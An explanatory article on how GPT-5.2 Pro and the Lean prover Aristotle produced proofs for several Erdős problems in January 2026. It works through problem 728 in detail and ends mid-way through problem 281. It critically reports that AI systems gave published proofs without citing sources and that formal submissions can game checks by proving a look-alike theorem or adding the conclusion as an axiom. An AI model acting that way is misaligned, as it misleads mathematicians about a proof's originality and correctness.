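# Terence Tao's "lowest hanging fruit" description of the Erdős problems GPT-5.2 solved in January 2026

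## What are the Erdős problems, and why did AI users turn to them?

The Erdős problems are mathematical questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed, or liked enough to repeat, over a career of more than 1,500 papers. Most belong to number theory, the study of whole numbers, or combinatorics, the study of how objects can be arranged. The website erdosproblems.com catalogues more than 1,100 of them. In January 2026, users of GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model that OpenAI offers to paying subscribers, produced proofs for several problems that the site listed as open. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the results and treated them as a real gain in what AI could do, but he also called the problems the "lowest hanging fruit", meaning that they were easy compared with the rest of the list and nobody had yet solved them. Whether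 that description is fair depends on what the list contains, what "open" means on it, and how people checked the proofs.

### Erdős and his questions

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, staying with friends and leaving questions behind in papers and letters. He attached prizes to many of these questions, according to Quanta Magazine's August 2026 article *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He offered a token $10 or $25 for some and thousands of dollars for those he thought hard or important. A foundation still pays the prizes.

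A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. One Erdős problem, which carries a $1,000 prize, is whether the largest Sidon set among the numbers from 1 to N has about √N members, with an error that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. Specialists have worked on such questions for decades. Another famous problem, the unit distance problem of 1946, is how many pairs among N points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Erdős cared about such problems because a well-chosen one can "isolate an essential difficulty in a particular area".

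Many of the others are closer to side remarks. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that contains many more questions. Problem 1043 first appeared in 1958 alongside 15 others. The catalogue lists both kinds together and gives each problem its own number and page. Bloom, the catalogue's curator, has criticized the whole list as a measure of AI partly because some of the problems are much harder and more important than others, and mathematicians have worked far more on some than on others, as he and Adamczewski explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 paper on a benchmark for AI systems.

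### Thomas Bloom's catalogue and the word "open"

The curator, Thomas Bloom, is a mathematician at the University of Manchester. He began collecting the problems in early 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which ones had solutions. He meant the list for private use and put it online mainly for convenience, using code written by ChatGPT. From the beginning, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

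Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that the catalogue omits questions that make little sense outside the technical paper they came from, and that its wording sometimes differs from Erdős's where the original was hard to follow. Some originals were also ambiguous, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible reading. In August 2025, with nearly 1,000 problems online, Bloom added a comment thread to each page. Professional mathematicians began exchanging arguments there with people such as Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier.

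By the end of October 2025 the site held 1,105 problems and listed 685 of them as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google DeepMind's attempt on the whole list, stresses that the "open" label does not always reflect the true state of the literature. Its definition of "open" comes from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) and means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician "attempted and failed to find a previously published solution" with an internet search. A problem can therefore be listed as open whether or not anyone has tried to solve it.

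Mathematicians were mistaking solved problems for open ones long before AI users did. Mehtaab Sawhney, now at Columbia University, worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful problem. The solution was already in print, in a paper titled only "On a problem of P. Erdős". The FAQ includes this warning for visitors: "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved".

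### The October 2025 claim

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney came across problem 339 while browsing the site. Suppose A is a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive share of all whole numbers. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney recalls thinking that the problem looked too approachable to still be open. The Erdős–Graham paper has roughly 700 citations, and any of the citing papers might have contained the answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, a screenshot of the problem's page, and the first query returned a reference to a published solution.

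Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to run the same kind of search on every problem listed as open. They found published solutions to ten problems and partial results on about ten others.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke accurately wrote on X that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. In *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, Ha (2025) quotes Bloom as explaining that "open" meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing,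 and Weil deleted the post.

Some of the reaction went too far the other way and understated the search. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the model "had simply scraped answers off the internet" (Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). The answer to problem 1043 is in a brief aside between two theorems of a 1961 paper, where the published review of that paper overlooked it, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and uses a different vocabulary. Finding these answers took a close reading of the mathematics, but it was not proving anything new, and the word "found" had left unclear which of the two was meant.

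After the episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to report on the site when searches with GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no answer. Their paper also describes a case in which GPT-5 gave a published proof without citing a source. Two researchers, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years, and after several bad arguments it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published exactly that proof almost three years earlier. After that, a proof that seemed to come from the model's own reasoning needed a literature check as much as one that came from a search.

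The publicity also drew people to the site. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that activity there had risen sharply since October. The site would naturally appeal to casual chatbot users because the questions are short, self-contained and collected in one place, each with a thread where knowledgeable people might read an attempted proof. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that AI labs also came to see that the site "could effectively be a benchmark".

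### From a prompt to a checked proof

Two of the AI users who turned to the problems were Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Liam Price, who left college without finishing and has no advanced training in mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that they began in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen open problems to a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later bought each of them a subscription to the Pro version.

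Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted the pair's first apparent success, a proof for problem 333, and wrote that, as far as they knew, no language model had previously solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second of its kind, and asked everyone on the site to put "greater focus on literature search".

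For the January proofs, Barreto and Price worded their prompts to suggest an easier question, because they had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress once they told it a problem was unsolved. Barreto described this as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". When the model returned a proof, Price pasted it into a new conversation, where the model had no memory of writing it, and had it look for errors. He repeated this until the result looked workable. Price said he could not judge the mathematics himself and relied on Barreto to find people who could.

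A second instance of the same model is a weak check on a proof, since it may well miss the same errors as the first. The next step was therefore to formalize the proof by translating it into Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. Barreto used Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs and can use an informal argument as a guide. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) reports that when the company ran the system on a few chapters of a real analysis textbook that Tao had written in Lean, it proved nearly all the exercises and produced explicit counterexamples to four that were false as printed.

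If Lean accepted the code, the proof went to the site's forum. Participants there compared the formal statement with the question Erdős seemed to have meant, and looked for earlier solutions. One user, KoishiChan, had a record of finding old papers that already solved problems for which AI had supposedly found new proofs. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes all these stages for the best known of the January results, including a round in which participants judged the first proof to be only a partial answer. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and prolific forum member, also worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code back into prose that mathematicians could read.

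### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, a proof is code attached to a precisely stated theorem. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the code only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from the Xena Project, says that "if the code compiles, the argument is complete and correct". This was a large gain for people who could not check the proofs themselves.

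The guarantee covers only the Lean proof, however, and not the prose that went into it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) gives an example. ChatGPT's draft relied on a certain map being an injection, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. It wasn't, but the mathematicians realized this only after Aristotle had finished a valid formal proof. Puzzled, they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with a variation that worked. Their published argument uses Aristotle's version. Formalization can thus supply part of the mathematics, which makes it harder to credit a proof to the chatbot alone.

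The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. A submission can prove something that only resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an extra axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these by having a separate program compare each submission with a trusted copy of the statement. Forum members took more informal precautions. In Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, a participant describes how Google's Gemini Deep Think proved an identity needed for problem 367 in about ten minutes, and how the participant then spent half an hour rewriting the proof in more elementary terms. The mathematician Boris Alexeev then had Aristotle complete the Lean version, but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

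Even an exact translation into Lean can miss the intended problem if the source is wrong. Google DeepMind's system correctly solved problem 75 as the site stated it, and Bloom had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then established that Erdős's formulation in that paper was flawed, so the proof didn't address the problem he had intended. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to read the argument in natural language to see whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem. Lean also cannot check whether a proof is new. For the DeepMind team, the longest and most arduous part of the work was finding out whether a solution was already in print and whether it answered the question.

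### Terence Tao's part

Tao, whom Quanta Magazine calls arguably the best-known mathematician alive, met Erdős when he was ten. Tao was one of many commenters on Bloom's site. In November 2025 he told van Doorn that an argument about problem 1102 had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn persuaded him that it did not.

In October 2025, The Decoder reported that Tao saw AI's most immediate value in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with only isolated examples of progress on difficult questions. When the January proofs arrived, Tao helped to check where their ideas had come from. A rumour spread on the forum that the final proof of problem 728 had relied on a human observation. Barreto denied this, and Tao then helped to settle the matter by saying the same. In a post on the result, Tao wrote of a "genuine increase in capability" but also noted that people had located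 similar results with similar proofs.

Tao and Bloom maintain the database behind the catalogue. Tao also started a public GitHub page, here called Tao's wiki, that tracks AI contributions to the problems and includes caveats on how to interpret them. By February 2026, the page showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old papers.

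## How did GPT-5.2 solve problem 728?

Problem 728 was marked as solved because GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof and nobody could find an earlier one. The work took three days in January 2026. The proof is elementary enough that readers can follow all of it and judge how hard the problem was.

### A question about factorials

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!b! divides n!, because n!/(a!b!) counts the ways to choose a objects out of n. Erdős had proved that whenever a!b! divides n!, a + b exceeds n by at most a constant times log n, the natural logarithm of n.

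Counting factors of 2 is enough to show why. By Legendre's formula, the number of factors of 2 in n! is n minus the number of 1s in n's binary form. So a!b! contains nearly a + b factors of 2, while n! contains nearly n. If a!b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most the total number of 1s in the binary forms of a and b. Neither a nor b is larger than n, so each has at most about 1.44 log n binary digits.

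Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) recalled this result near the end of *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, among "a few random remarks". They then multiplied n! by k!, where k is the excess a + b − n, and asked whether a!b! can divide the product when a and b are both larger than some fixed fraction ε of n and k is larger than c log n for a constant c. Problem 728 comes from this question, and a full answer should give infinitely many such triples a, b, n for every c.

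The extra factor k! contains nearly k factors of 2, almost exactly as many as n! lacked. The prime 2 therefore no longer limits the excess, and it is unclear whether anything else does.

The same paper had already answered the question for small c a few lines earlier, so only larger values of c remained to be proved. It states that, for small c, (2n)! is divisible by n! times the factorial of n + c log n (rounded down) for almost every n. It omits the details of this and some neighboring results because "the proofs are fairly simple". Any number that divides (2n)! also divides k!(2n)!, so the result still holds when k! is included.

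### The missing condition

As printed in 1975, the question has a trivial answer. If a = b = n, then k is also n, and both sides equal n! times n!, so one divides the other. The excess is n, far more than any multiple of log n. The wording allows this because it sets lower limits on a and b but no upper ones.

Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that users of the site had reconstructed the intended version only in the few months before the proof. He thought this helped explain why the literature contained no solution. Anyone who had looked up the problem earlier would have found a trivial question or had to guess what was meant.

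Sothanaphan suggests requiring both a and b to stay below (1 − ε)n, which rules out the trivial answers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page that states the problem in Lean, instead requires the excess k to lie between c₁ log n and c₂ log n, for any given constants c₁ < c₂. This has nearly the same effect, because if b is at least εn and the total is barely more than n, a can't be much more than (1 − ε)n. The theorem from the January work satisfies both conditions, and according to Google DeepMind it "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

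### Three days in January

On 4 January, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had built from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem statement on the site was still vague, and the proof resolved one reading of it. Forum participants discussed which reading Erdős had meant, agreed on a different one, and classed the proof as a partial result.

On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover the version the forum had chosen. The model produced a new argument for that version, and Aristotle finished the formal proof on 6 January. The informal proof had minor errors, which Aristotle fixed on its own, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Later that day, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own output to get a simpler proof, which Sothanaphan's prose version follows.

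People therefore chose the problem, decided what it meant and asked for a stronger result. Tao said the AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on its first attempt. The feedback Sothanaphan records was about the problem's statement, not the mathematics of the proof. It still mattered a good deal, because for fifty years the problem had had neither a sound statement nor a solution.

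### From factorials to carries

The proof uses only triples in which b is half of n and a is slightly more than half. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n = k. The question is now whether (m+k)!m! divides (2m)!k!.

The binomial coefficient C(n, r) = n!/(r!(n−r)!) is the number of ways to choose r objects out of n. Dividing both sides by m!m!k! simplifies the question to whether C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m).

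The divisibility holds in some small cases and fails in others. For m = 3 and k = 2, C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20. In the original terms, this is the case a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, where 5!3! = 720 divides 6!2! = 1,440. For m = 4 and k = 2, C(6, 2) = 15 doesn't divide C(8, 4) = 70, because 70 isn't a multiple of 3.

One number divides another if no prime occurs more often in the first number's factorization than in the second's, so the proof can treat each prime p separately. It uses Ernst Kummer's 1852 theorem that the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p.

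For k = 2, the primes that matter in the two small cases are these:

| m | Prime p | m in base p | Carries in m + m | Factors of p in C(m+2, 2) | Enough carries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In base 3, the number 4 is written 11. Adding 11 + 11 gives 22 with no carry, and a single missing carry is enough to make the division fail.

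### Where the factor k! helps

The next step bounds how many carries the proof needs. C(m+k, k) is the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divided by k!. Any k consecutive numbers contain either as many multiples of p as 1, 2, …, k do or one more, and the same holds for multiples of p², p³ and so on. Dividing by k! therefore cancels every factor of p except one for each extra multiple. The number of factors left is at most the exponent of the highest power of p that divides any one of the k numbers.

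The proof now needs an m such that, for every prime p, adding m to itself in base p produces at least as many carries as the number of times p divides any one of m+1, …, m+k. For k ≥ 2, m = 4 fails because 3 divides m + 2 = 6, but adding 4 to itself in base 3 produces no carries.

Every prime p larger than 2k satisfies the condition automatically. If p divides m + i exactly J times, where i is at most k, then m is i less than a multiple of p^J. The last digit of m in base p is therefore p − i, and the J − 1 digits before it are all p − 1. These digits are all more than half of p, so doubling m produces a carry at each of them, which gives the J carries the proof requires.

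For example, let p = 7, k = 3 and m = 47. Then m + 2 is 49, which is divisible by 7 twice. In base 7, 47 is written 65, and both digits carry when you add 65 to itself.

### Counting the good values of m

Primes up to 2k need more work, and for these the proof shows that a suitable m exists without constructing one. It fixes a large number M, sets k to about c log M, and considers all the whole numbers m from M to 2M. The primes are then at most about 2c log M, which is tiny compared with M, so m has many digits when written in base p for any of these primes p.

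The digits of a typical m behave as if they were random. The proof uses only about the lowest nine-tenths of them, because these take each possible combination of values almost equally often as m goes from M to 2M. In base 2, half of the digits are large enough to force a carry. For an odd prime p, the fraction is (p − 1)/(2p), which is at least a third. Since m has about log M / log p digits in base p, a typical m produces at least on the order of log M / log log M carries.

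An unlucky m could have far fewer large digits. The proof bounds how many m are unlucky with Chernoff's inequality, a standard result in probability. It implies, for example, that a thousand coin tosses are extremely unlikely to give fewer than 250 heads. If the expected number of large digits is μ, the share of possible digit patterns with fewer than half that many is at most e^(−μ/8).

An m can also fail because one of m+1, …, m+k is divisible by an unusually high power of p, which Sothanaphan calls a spike. Spikes are rare because only about one number in pˢ is divisible by pˢ. The proof allows the exponent to exceed its usual level for k consecutive numbers by about 10 log log M, and shows that very few values of m exceed this limit.

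For large enough M, log M / log log M is far larger than any constant multiple of log log M, so an m that is neither short of carries nor affected by a spike has more carries than it needs. There are at most 2k primes to consider, and the failures for all of them add up to less than the number of candidates between M and 2M, so at least one m must be, in Sothanaphan's words, "carry-rich but spike-free".

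Any c between c₁ and c₂ puts k in the required range, because log n and log M differ by only a bounded amount. The argument works for every large M, so it gives infinitely many triples.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained Kummer's theorem, so Aristotle could use it. The Lean file includes its own proof of the probability bound. Tao noticed that the argument proves far more than the problem required. It still works when k is as large as exp(c√log n) for some small constant c, and this bound grows much faster than log n.

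### Carl Pomerance's earlier paper

KoishiChan, the forum's most successful finder of old solutions, found none for problem 728. The most closely related earlier work was a paper by Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College, titled *Divisors of the middle binomial coefficient* (Pomerance, 2014). Accounts of the problem date the paper to either 2014 or 2015 because the draft is dated 13 July 2014 and the *American Mathematical Monthly* published the article in its August–September 2015 issue.

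The number n + 1 always divides C(2n, n). Pomerance asked whether the same is true of n + k for any other fixed k. The answer is no, but for every positive k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n, meaning that the proportion of n up to x that are exceptions shrinks to zero as x grows.

The proof of this result splits the primes at 2k. For primes above 2k, it uses the same run of large digits to get the carries. For a prime p below 2k, it compares the digits of n to coin tosses, then separately bounds how many n have too few carries and how many make n + k divisible by an unusually high power of p. The proof of problem 728 follows the same plan at each stage.

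Sothanaphan points to two differences from Pomerance's theorem. In problem 728, k grows with n, and the divisor is the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) instead of the single number n + k. The 2015 article had already partly covered both, remarking that the proof is easy to adapt to the whole product (n+1)(n+2)…(n+k), and that k may then grow with n if it grows slowly enough.

That remark could not have settled problem 728 for large c. The product (m+1)…(m+k) is divisible by k!, so it has nearly k factors of 2, if not more. C(2m, m) has as many factors of 2 as m has 1s in binary, which is usually about half the number of binary digits in m, or 0.72 log m. When k is larger than that, the product fails to divide C(2m, m) for almost every m. A proof for larger k has to use the k! in Erdős's question to cancel the extra factors of 2, as GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle's proof did.

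Forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, and on 11 January he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding one lemma, which was identical to the cancellation step. In a five-page note, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026), he then proved that C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m and every k up to exp(0.8√log m). When m is 10¹⁰⁰, log m is about 230 and this limit is about 190,000. As m grows, the limit eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log m, so the note also settles problem 728.

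GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle still produced the first known answer to the question. Their proof adds to Pomerance's article the cancellation step and the check that everything else still works when k grows like log n. The cancellation step is useful, but its proof takes only a paragraph. Pomerance's quick reply also suggests that a specialist could have solved the problem without much trouble, although he had the considerable advantage of already knowing that the answer was yes and that a method like his own would prove it.

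Pomerance's article was more than ten years old by then, so GPT-5.2's training data may well have included it, though that would be hard to confirm or rule out. Tao's post had already described the result as largely in line with other recent cases of AI applying existing methods to Erdős problems.

### Writing and rewriting the proof

Tao wrote that he found the new ability to write and rewrite explanations of a proof quickly with AI "more interesting than the solution itself". The formal proof of problem 728 was certain to be correct but hard to read, and people needed to understand the argument before they could judge how new it was. Sothanaphan gives this as a reason for producing the prose version.

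Several people on the forum used different AI tools to translate the Lean code into ordinary mathematical language, fill gaps and connect the argument to earlier research. According to The Decoder, Tao called an early version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though readable enough to convey the main ideas. After a few more rounds, he judged the text to be roughly at the standard of a research paper. By contrast, he said, writing even one readable manuscript normally takes a great deal of time.

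The history of Sothanaphan's paper supports the point about speed. The first version appeared on 12 January, six days after the Lean proof, and the third on 15 January. By 27 January, Sothanaphan had added a comparison with Pomerance's note and a more general theorem that also covers the related problem 729.

Some of the rewriting improved the mathematics. The original proof counts only digits that force a carry by themselves, and in base 3 these are a third of all digits. But a smaller digit can also produce a carry if it receives one from the digit before it. In base 3, doubling the digit 1 gives 2, and an incoming carry makes it 3, which produces a carry. When these carries are included, about half of all positions carry, whatever the prime. The improvement, which Sothanaphan worked out in a conversation with ChatGPT, gave the same constants as Pomerance's note.

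Despite the speed, the work still needed a careful human reader. Sothanaphan says that ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text, but that he rewrote significant parts and checked everything by hand until he was about as confident as he would want to be before submitting his own work to a journal.

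## Which other problems did GPT-5.2 solve, and how new were the proofs?

Between Christmas 2025 and the end of January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for at least six other problems on Bloom's list. For problems 333, 397 and 281, which Erdős and Graham included in a collection published in 1980, people soon found that the answer was already known or followed quickly from old theorems. By early February nobody had found an earlier solution to problems 729, 401 or 205, but the proofs stay close to existing arguments.

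### Problem 333: sums that cover a sparse set

A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. The square numbers are an example. Problem 333 is the question of whether, for every set A of density zero, there is a set B that has far fewer than √N members up to N and includes, for each member of A, two numbers that add up to it.

The size of B is compared with √N because b numbers have only about b²/2 pairwise sums. To produce every number up to N, B would need at least about √(2N) members. A sparse A contains far fewer numbers, so a smaller B might seem to be enough.

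It isn't, because there are too few small sets B to cover all the sets A. Consider all the sets A that consist of n numbers up to N. If B has at most √N/2 members, it produces at most about N/8 sums, so it works for only about one in 8ⁿ of these sets A. There are at most N^b sets B with b members, which is less than eⁿ if b is less than n/log N. Together, these sets B work for at most about (e/8)ⁿ of the sets A, a tiny fraction when n is large. Almost every A therefore needs a B with at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller.

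Erdős and Donald Newman published this bound in 1977, three years before the question appeared. Feng and colleagues describe the remaining step. If n is about N^0.6, then n/log N is larger than √N/2 for large N, so a typical A needs a B with at least √N/2 members. Placing one such A in each of a series of widely separated ranges gives a union that still has density zero, but no B that covers it can have far fewer than √N members in every range.

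KoishiChan corrected Barreto and Price's Christmas claim to have solved the problem. According to Feng and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team already knew about the 1977 paper because their research agent, Aletheia, had found it when they ran the agent on the whole list in early December. Aletheia's answer went through the 1977 argument without mentioning Erdős and Newman, then gave the reference in its last line. Without that line, the answer would have looked like an original proof.

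The paper was also easy to miss because its theorem concerns finite sets and it mentions the extension to infinite sets only briefly, as a familiar process. Feng and colleagues find it somewhat puzzling that Erdős asked the question, since his own theorem answers it almost immediately.

### Problem 729: factorials without the small primes

Problem 729 is closely related to problem 728. It concerns Erdős's logarithmic limit on how far a + b can exceed n when a!b! divides n!, and whether the excess can be larger if small primes are ignored. Specifically, the problem is whether, for every constant C, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n with a + b > n + C log n such that the denominator of n!/(a!b!), in lowest terms, has only prime factors below some limit. This limit can depend on C but not on n.

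The answer is yes, and the triples from problem 728, with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, work again. This time there is no extra factor k! to help with the division, so for each relevant prime p, adding m to itself in base p must produce at least as many carries as there are factors of p in (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k).

That product has about k/(p − 1) factors of p, while a typical m produces about log m/(2 log p) carries. If k is C log m, there are enough carries whenever (p − 1)/log p exceeds 2C, apart from terms that are much smaller for large m. Every prime above a certain size meets this condition, so it is enough to ignore 2 and 3 when C = 1, and the primes up to 89 when C = 10.

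The solution came on 10 January, four days after Aristotle finished the formal proof for problem 728. Sothanaphan reports that modifications of the 728 argument solved problems 729 and 401.

Barreto, who was partly responsible for all three results, also co-authored Feng and colleagues' paper, where he stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones, in this case Pomerance's. The site lists the three problems separately, so counting them as three solved problems means counting much the same idea three times.

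### Problem 205: a power of 2 plus a simple number

Problem 205 asks whether every large enough whole number n is the sum of a power of 2 and a number m with fewer than log log m prime factors, counting repeats. Numbers of that size have about log log m prime factors on average, so m only needs slightly fewer than average. Each power of 2 below n gives another candidate for m, and it is easy to show that almost every n has a suitable one. The question is whether there are arbitrarily large exceptions.

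Mathematicians have long studied related questions with a prime in place of m. Nikolai Romanoff proved in 1934 that a positive share of whole numbers are a power of 2 plus a prime. Erdős later showed that a positive share of odd numbers cannot be written this way.

Barreto and a forum member with the username Leeham used ChatGPT and Aristotle to prove that the answer to problem 205 is no. They showed that for infinitely many n, subtracting any power of 2 below n leaves a number with at least a constant times √(log n/log log n) prime factors, which is far more than log log n when n is large. The site had recorded the result by 14 January.

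A short construction gives a bound of this size by choosing a number s and making n divisible by 2^s. If k is at least s, then n − 2^k is also divisible by 2^s, so it has at least s prime factors. That leaves only the powers 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(s−1). The construction assigns a different odd prime p to each of these powers 2^k and requires n to have the same remainder as 2^k when divided by p^s. Then p^s divides n − 2^k, so n − 2^k again has at least s prime factors.

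The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result on combining remainders, guarantees an n that meets all these conditions and is no larger than the product of 2^s and all the p^s. If the primes are the smallest available, the logarithm of that product is about s² log s, so s is at least of the order of √(log n/log log n).

With s = 2 and the primes 3 and 5, the construction gives n = 352. Subtracting 1 leaves 351 = 3³ × 13, and subtracting 2 leaves 350 = 2 × 5² × 7. Subtracting any higher power of 2 below 352 leaves a multiple of 4, so every difference has at least two prime factors. Larger values of s make the minimum number of prime factors as large as you like.

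Feng and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 Pro's solution "appears similar in spirit" to a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's comment thread. A heuristic argument is not a proof, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle deserve credit for supplying one. But in a proof this short, the idea is the main contribution, and van Doorn had already posted a similar one. He had foreseen this sort of competition. Quanta Magazine reports that he took six months off work in 2024 to do mathematics, thinking that if he wanted to finish his projects, "and I want them to be mine, now is the time."

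### Problem 397: an identity from a Chinese olympiad test

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2x, x), which begin 2, 6, 20, 70, 252. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of them equal a product of others, without using any coefficient twice.

Neel Somani, a software engineer, gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, the model produced a proof, Aristotle formalized it and Tao accepted it. The answer is no, because there is an infinite family of solutions. If c(x) stands for C(2x, x), then for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

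c(k) × c(2k − 2) × c(8k² − 8k + 2) = c(k − 1) × c(2k) × c(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3 this becomes c(3) × c(4) × c(50) = c(2) × c(6) × c(49). The first two factors on the left give 20 × 70 = 1,400, and the first two on the right give 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 99/25 times as large. Each central binomial coefficient c(x) is 4 − 2/x times the one before it, so c(50) is 4 − 2/50 = 99/25 times c(49), which makes the two sides equal.

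The expression 8k² − 8k + 2 comes from the same calculation. For a general k, the first two factors on the right exceed those on the left by a factor of 4 − 1/(2k − 1)². The third pair balances this when 4 − 2/x has the same value, which gives x = 2(2k − 1)² = 8k² − 8k + 2.

Aletheia had found the same family in December, but the DeepMind team was still checking its results and had not announced it. Then someone noticed that the problem was a variant of an exam question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) identifies the exam question as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues note that one person discussing the question online had called it "too easy".

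Tao's acceptance and the Lean proof confirmed that the identity was correct, and anyone comfortable with school algebra can also check it. A search of research journals would probably have missed the earlier version, because olympiad solutions usually circulate in training materials and on web forums.

It is unclear whether either AI system had learned the solution from such a source. Feng and colleagues searched the log of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that the system had taken the answer directly from the earlier solution, but could not rule out that it had picked up the idea in training. The two systems may have found the same family because they drew on a common source, or just because it is the easiest way to make the factors cancel.

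### Problem 281: covering the whole numbers with congruence classes

Problem 281 is the most interesting of these cases because the proof appears to be new, even though the theorem turned out to be old. It concerns congruence classes. A congruence class is the set of all whole numbers that leave a given remainder when you divide by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, the class of 1 modulo 4 contains 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

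The problem concerns an infinite list of moduli, with one residue class chosen for each. The list is such that the numbers left uncovered have density zero, whichever classes you choose. The problem asks whether a finite part of the list is almost as effective. That is, for every ε > 0, is there a k such that the first k moduli leave a set of density less than ε uncovered, whichever classes you choose?

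The difficulty is that infinitely many classes can together cover every positive whole number even when any finite number of them leaves most uncovered. Take the classes of 1 modulo 4, 2 modulo 16, 3 modulo 64, and so on. Together they cover every positive whole number, since the first contains 1, the second contains 2, the third contains 3, and so on. But their densities are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which add up to only 1/3, so any finite number of these classes leaves at least two thirds of the whole numbers uncovered.

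This doesn't disprove the claim in problem 281, because these moduli don't satisfy the problem's assumption. If you choose the multiples of each modulus, you cover only the multiples of 4, since all multiples of 16, 64 and the later moduli are also multiples of 4. That leaves three quarters of the numbers uncovered. But the example shows that a proof can't just assume that what holds at every finite stage also holds in the limit.

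Somani again prompted GPT-5.2 Pro, which used ergodic theory, the study of how often a moving point visits each part of a space, to prove that the answer is yes. The proof is by contradiction. If the answer were no, then there would be some ε > 0 such that, for every k, some choice of classes for the first k moduli would leave at least a share ε uncovered. Since each modulus has only finitely many classes, there would then be a single infinite choice whose first k classes left at least a share ε uncovered for every k.

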